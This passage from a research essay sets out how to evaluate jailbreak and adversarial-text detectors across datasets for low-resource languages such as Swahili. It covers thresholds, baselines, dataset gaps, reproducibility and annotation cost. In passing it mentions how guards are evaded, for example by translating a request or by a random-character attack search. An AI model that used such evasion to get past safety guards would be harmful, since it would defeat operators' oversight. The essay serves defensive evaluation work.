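7. For adversarial prompts, define success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automatic evaluators, using the same judge model for all those that need one. Because their definitions differ, one evaluator can reject a response that another counts as a successful jailbreak.

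8. Fix the threshold on one dataset and keep it for all the others.

The last step can be written as a formula. Let s_A(x) be the score that a detector trained on dataset A gives to text x. Choose the threshold t_A so that the detector flags at most 5% of the benign texts in a part of A that it didn't train on. Then, for another dataset B,

TPR(A→B) = share of attacks in B with s_A(x) ≥ t_A,

FPR(A→B) = share of benign texts in B with s_A(x) ≥ t_A.

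Doing this for every pair of datasets gives a train-by-test matrix. Each cell needs both rates and the AUC, because one can be poor while the others are good. Here is one row with invented numbers.

| Trained on A, tested on | Attacks caught | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (unseen part) | 90% | 5% | 0.97 |
| B | 88% | 30% | 0.90 |
| C | 35% | 6% | 0.70 |

On B, the detector still ranks most attacks above most benign texts, but the threshold is too low. An operator could correct the threshold with a few hundred benign texts from B. On C, the ranking itself is poor, so no threshold would help much.

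Each rate also needs a confidence interval that accounts for related texts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger resample their agent runs 1,000 times. I would resample the 58 user requests instead, because translating one request into Turkish raised the share of its actions that a guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Intervals based on runs may be too narrow to reflect how much a single request can affect the results.

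### Five baselines that need no rare tools

A new detector's results in the matrix mean little without other detectors' results to compare them with. Five baseline methods would be enough for most comparisons, and none of them requires a synonym dictionary or a part-of-speech tagger.

A character n-gram classifier counts short sequences of letters and learns which ones are common in attacks. It runs on a laptop, works in any script and can handle misspellings and mixed languages. It suits Swahili, which builds words by adding prefixes to a stem, so *anapika* (he or she cooks) and *wanapika* (they cook) share most of their letters. Its main use is to identify datasets that are too easy. If it scores nearly as well as a large model, the dataset probably contains patterns that distinguish attacks but have little to do with harm.

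AFRIGUARD may be such a case. In the one Swahili pair that Azime and colleagues print, the safe prompt opens with *Je*, which marks a question, and the unsafe one with *Andika*, which means "write". If the rest of the data follow this pattern, a classifier could do well by separating questions from commands. One pair isn't enough to show that they do, but an n-gram classifier could test this in minutes.

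For altered text, a word-removal score needs only the victim model. It is a simplified form of WDR that doesn't have to learn from example attacks:

r(x) = max over i of [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x∖i)],

where ŷ is the victim's label for the text x and x∖i is the text without word i. A high score means that the label depends on one word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between words, so there the method would have to remove short runs of characters. It will raise many false alarms on short texts, but so do most of its rivals. The same run of the victim provides its confidence in the original text, so the MSP score comes free.

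Fine-tuning a multilingual encoder on each dataset in turn shows what ordinary supervised training can do. Azime and colleagues trained AfroXLMR for ten rounds with three random seeds, which a small university group could repeat. The weights are public, so the provider can't withdraw them.

A current guard model represents what an operator could install today. It should have public weights, and the paper should name the exact version. Many guards output only a label, but the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe" can be used as a score with a threshold. The wording of the instruction can also affect the result, so Azime and colleagues averaged over five wordings for every model except the paid ones.

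The remaining baseline translates each prompt into English and gives it to an English guard. Lemofouet and colleagues say this is always better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages, which slightly overstates the results of the toxicity study they cite. Translated datasets also give this baseline an unfair advantage, because translating their prompts back largely recovers the English originals. On altered text, translation may undo the attack, so the baseline mainly suits the prompt datasets.

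### Could we fill in a matrix for Swahili?

Swahili is a good test case because at least five public datasets include it.

| Dataset | Swahili data | Benign examples | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 315 prompts | None | A prompt |
| TukaBench | 986 prompts | 100 | A prompt |
| AFRIGUARD | 960 training, 20 validation and 982 test prompts | About half | A prompt |
| UbuntuGuard | 1,899 training and 435 test conversations | Conversations that follow the policy | A conversation, judged against a policy |
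| LinguaGuardBench | 1,220 agent actions for 58 requests | 868 safe actions | An action |

It helps to check the dataset files themselves, because published summaries can be wrong. For example, Abdullahi and colleagues' comparison table lists MultiJail as having no African language, although it includes Swahili.

UbuntuGuard and LinguaGuardBench don't belong in the matrix. UbuntuGuard's compliant and non-compliant conversations start from the same expert questions, so its labels can't apply to the user's prompt. LinguaGuardBench's labels apply to actions. In the other three datasets, "harmful" and "unsafe" are close enough in meaning to merge, as are "benign" and "safe".

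Categories are harder to map. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) argues that homemade category lists make results impossible to compare, and bases its own list on the 12 hazards in AILuminate, a public standard from the industry group MLCommons. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, maps several datasets to the MLCommons hazards and puts labels without a counterpart into "Others", which has separate versions for harmful and harmless content. This avoids forced matches, but a large "Others" group would not be very informative.

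Five of TukaBench's ten categories closely match an AFRIGUARD category by definition: physical harm, expert advice, sexual content, harassment and privacy. TukaBench's malware category could fit any of three AFRIGUARD categories. The five close matches cover 190 of the 343 prompts in AfriJail, the part of TukaBench that started from new prompts by writers in Nigeria. Of those 190, 115 are about physical harm and only 10 are about privacy, so a comparison by category is realistic for little besides physical harm.

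With only the two merged labels, the matrix would look like this.

| Trained on | AFRIGUARD test | TukaBench, plain translations | TukaBench, African content | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFRIGUARD | TPR and FPR | TPR and FPR, with 100 benign prompts | TPR only | TPR only |
| TukaBench, plain translations | TPR and FPR, from fewer than 200 training prompts | TPR and FPR, after splitting 200 prompts | TPR only, without adapted copies of the training prompts | TPR only |
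| MultiJail | Impossible without benign prompts | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Only the AFRIGUARD row has enough training data to be very useful, and even there, the 20 validation prompts are too few to set a threshold. They also seem to come from training scenarios, because the training and test sets together account for all 491 Swahili scenarios. Holding out a quarter of the training scenarios would be better, and would leave about 120 safe prompts for setting the threshold.

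That one row would still be informative because TukaBench's plain translations pair harmful and benign requests with nearly the same wording. A detector that had learned to separate questions from commands would do badly on them. If a detector kept its AFRIGUARD score there, that would be good evidence that it wasn't relying on this distinction.

Outside AFRIGUARD, the matrix couldn't measure false alarms on prompts with African content, because TukaBench's benign prompts have no African versions. It would measure the detection of harmful prompts, not of jailbreaks. No cell would contain a set of prompts that Swahili speakers composed in Swahili, because all three datasets rely on translation. TukaBench and AFRIGUARD both used Google Translate for the first draft, so even a comparison across those two would involve the same translation system.

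Questions left out of UbuntuGuard may offer a partial remedy. In a project led by Google, experts wrote 8,091 questions in seven languages, and Abdullahi and colleagues used only English ones to build UbuntuGuard. Kenya was one of the six countries involved, so some of the unused questions may be in Swahili. They would still need labels and benign counterparts.

### What breaks a reproduction

Commercial models can become unavailable, as Grok-3 and Grok-4 did during Akinode and colleagues' study. Both models' results are incomplete, so the study's main averages leave out isiXhosa for all models. The two models also produced 600 of the 1,500 responses that native speakers labelled. Nobody can generate those responses again, so the labels are useful only with the stored text. Grok-3 also wrote AFRIGUARD's prompts, so a team that wanted more of the same kind would have to use a different model.

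A fixed random seed isn't always enough to reproduce the attack prompts. Akinode and colleagues used one for an attack that adds random characters to prompts, but the search for each prompt stops when the judge, GPT-4.1, labels a response as jailbroken. The final prompts therefore depend on the target model and the judge as well as the seed.

Even a model with public weights can behave differently from one installation to another. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran Gemma 4 26B as a managed service and as a copy they deployed themselves on the same cloud platform, and the verdicts matched 98% of the time. The other 2% would be about 24 of their 1,220 actions. A difference of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two detectors that are a point or two apart.

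Translation services change without notice. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate in October 2025, and Azime and colleagues used a named version of it in May 2026. Akinode and colleagues name the service but not the date. Publishing the translations solves this problem for the dataset, but the translate-into-English baseline also has to translate new inputs, and an open model with fixed settings is safer for that.

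Datasets can also change after release. Marivate mentions a widely used African translation dataset that other researchers later had to correct. Scores from before and after such a correction come from different tests, so each release needs a version number. Demirkiran and Ernstberger freeze their files with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

Hashes would also help when a dataset's builders restrict access, because a team that obtains a copy could confirm that it has the same file as an earlier study. A team that is refused access can't run its detector on the data unless the builders agree to do it.

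A shared task could test everyone's detectors on other datasets. Marivate describes how these competitions multiplied for low-resource languages between 2019 and 2022, and warns about score-chasing. A task on detectors could limit this if it kept the test data private, got that data from a different team than the training data, and ranked entries by their lowest score instead of their average.

### How the existing datasets measure up

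No dataset for a low-resource language meets the whole protocol.

| Dataset | Source texts | Split by source | Clean or benign counterparts | Human labels | Help for a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTS (Tibetan) | News titles; sentiment texts translated from Chinese | Test only | Originals exist; no unaltered test set described | Three annotators accepted every text; no agreement figure | Code and 12 victim models |
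| destroR (Bangla) | Existing sentiment datasets | Uses their test splits | Originals, with failed attacks | No check of the altered texts | Code, victim models and predictions |
| MultiJail | Translated | Test only | None | Native speakers checked a sample of translations | Prompts only; the models date from 2023 |
| TukaBench | Translated, partly adapted | Test only | 100 benign prompts | Native speakers labelled 1,500 responses | Code, prompts and human labels; two models withdrawn |
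| AFRIGUARD | Model-written and translated | Yes, for the test set | Safe and unsafe prompts for each scenario | Three per prompt, on the English text; agreement after review | Data and named translation version |
| UbuntuGuard | Expert questions, model-written conversations, machine-translated | Not described | Compliant version of each conversation | Four volunteers checked 20 translations each | Data and code |
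| LinguaGuardBench | 58 translated requests | Test only | Safe and unsafe actions | Inherited from English; nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic | Frozen files and all 489,000 verdicts |

A dataset that combined the best parts of three projects (AFRIGUARD's scenarios, destroR's records of failed attacks and LinguaGuardBench's frozen files) would already be better than anything available. Only people can fill the largest gap, which is in the first column.

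### How many hours would one language take?

Akinode and colleagues report that correcting a translated prompt took 4 to 6 minutes, and that correcting one and adapting it to local life took 7 to 10 minutes. At those speeds, the Swahili part of TukaBench would have taken roughly 70 to 100 hours, not counting work on the code-switched prompts or labeling the responses.

Native speakers could, for example, write a new set of 1,200 prompts themselves: 800 benign, 200 plainly harmful and 200 adversarial. The estimate below assumes that writing a prompt takes as long as adapting one. The other times are guesses.

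| Task | Time assumed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write 1,200 prompts | 7–10 minutes each | 140–200 |
| Label every prompt, three people | 1 minute per label | 60 |
| Label a response to each adversarial prompt, three people | 2 minutes per label | 20 |
| Discuss 120 disputed prompts, three people | 5 minutes each | 30 |
| Train five people and run a pilot | 6 hours each | 30 |
| Coordinate and check samples | A tenth of the rest | 28–34 |
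| Total | | about 310–375 |

At seven minutes per prompt, writing one dataset would take one person eight or nine weeks of full-time work. A good benign prompt may take less time and a working adversarial prompt much more, so the total could be well off in either direction. A cross-dataset test needs a second set from a different team, which roughly doubles the work.

Altered text should take fewer hours of work, because software writes the candidates. If three people each spent a minute on each of 1,000 pairs, checking them would take 50 hours of work in total. The number of pairs that would pass is hard to predict, since most automatic attacks have failed strict checks in both English and Tibetan.

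Anyone who budgets from TukaBench's pay rates should first convert them to hourly pay. Akinode and colleagues agreed with the annotators to pay $0.50 per prompt. An adapted prompt took 7 to 10 minutes, so the rate was about $3.00 to $4.30 an hour.
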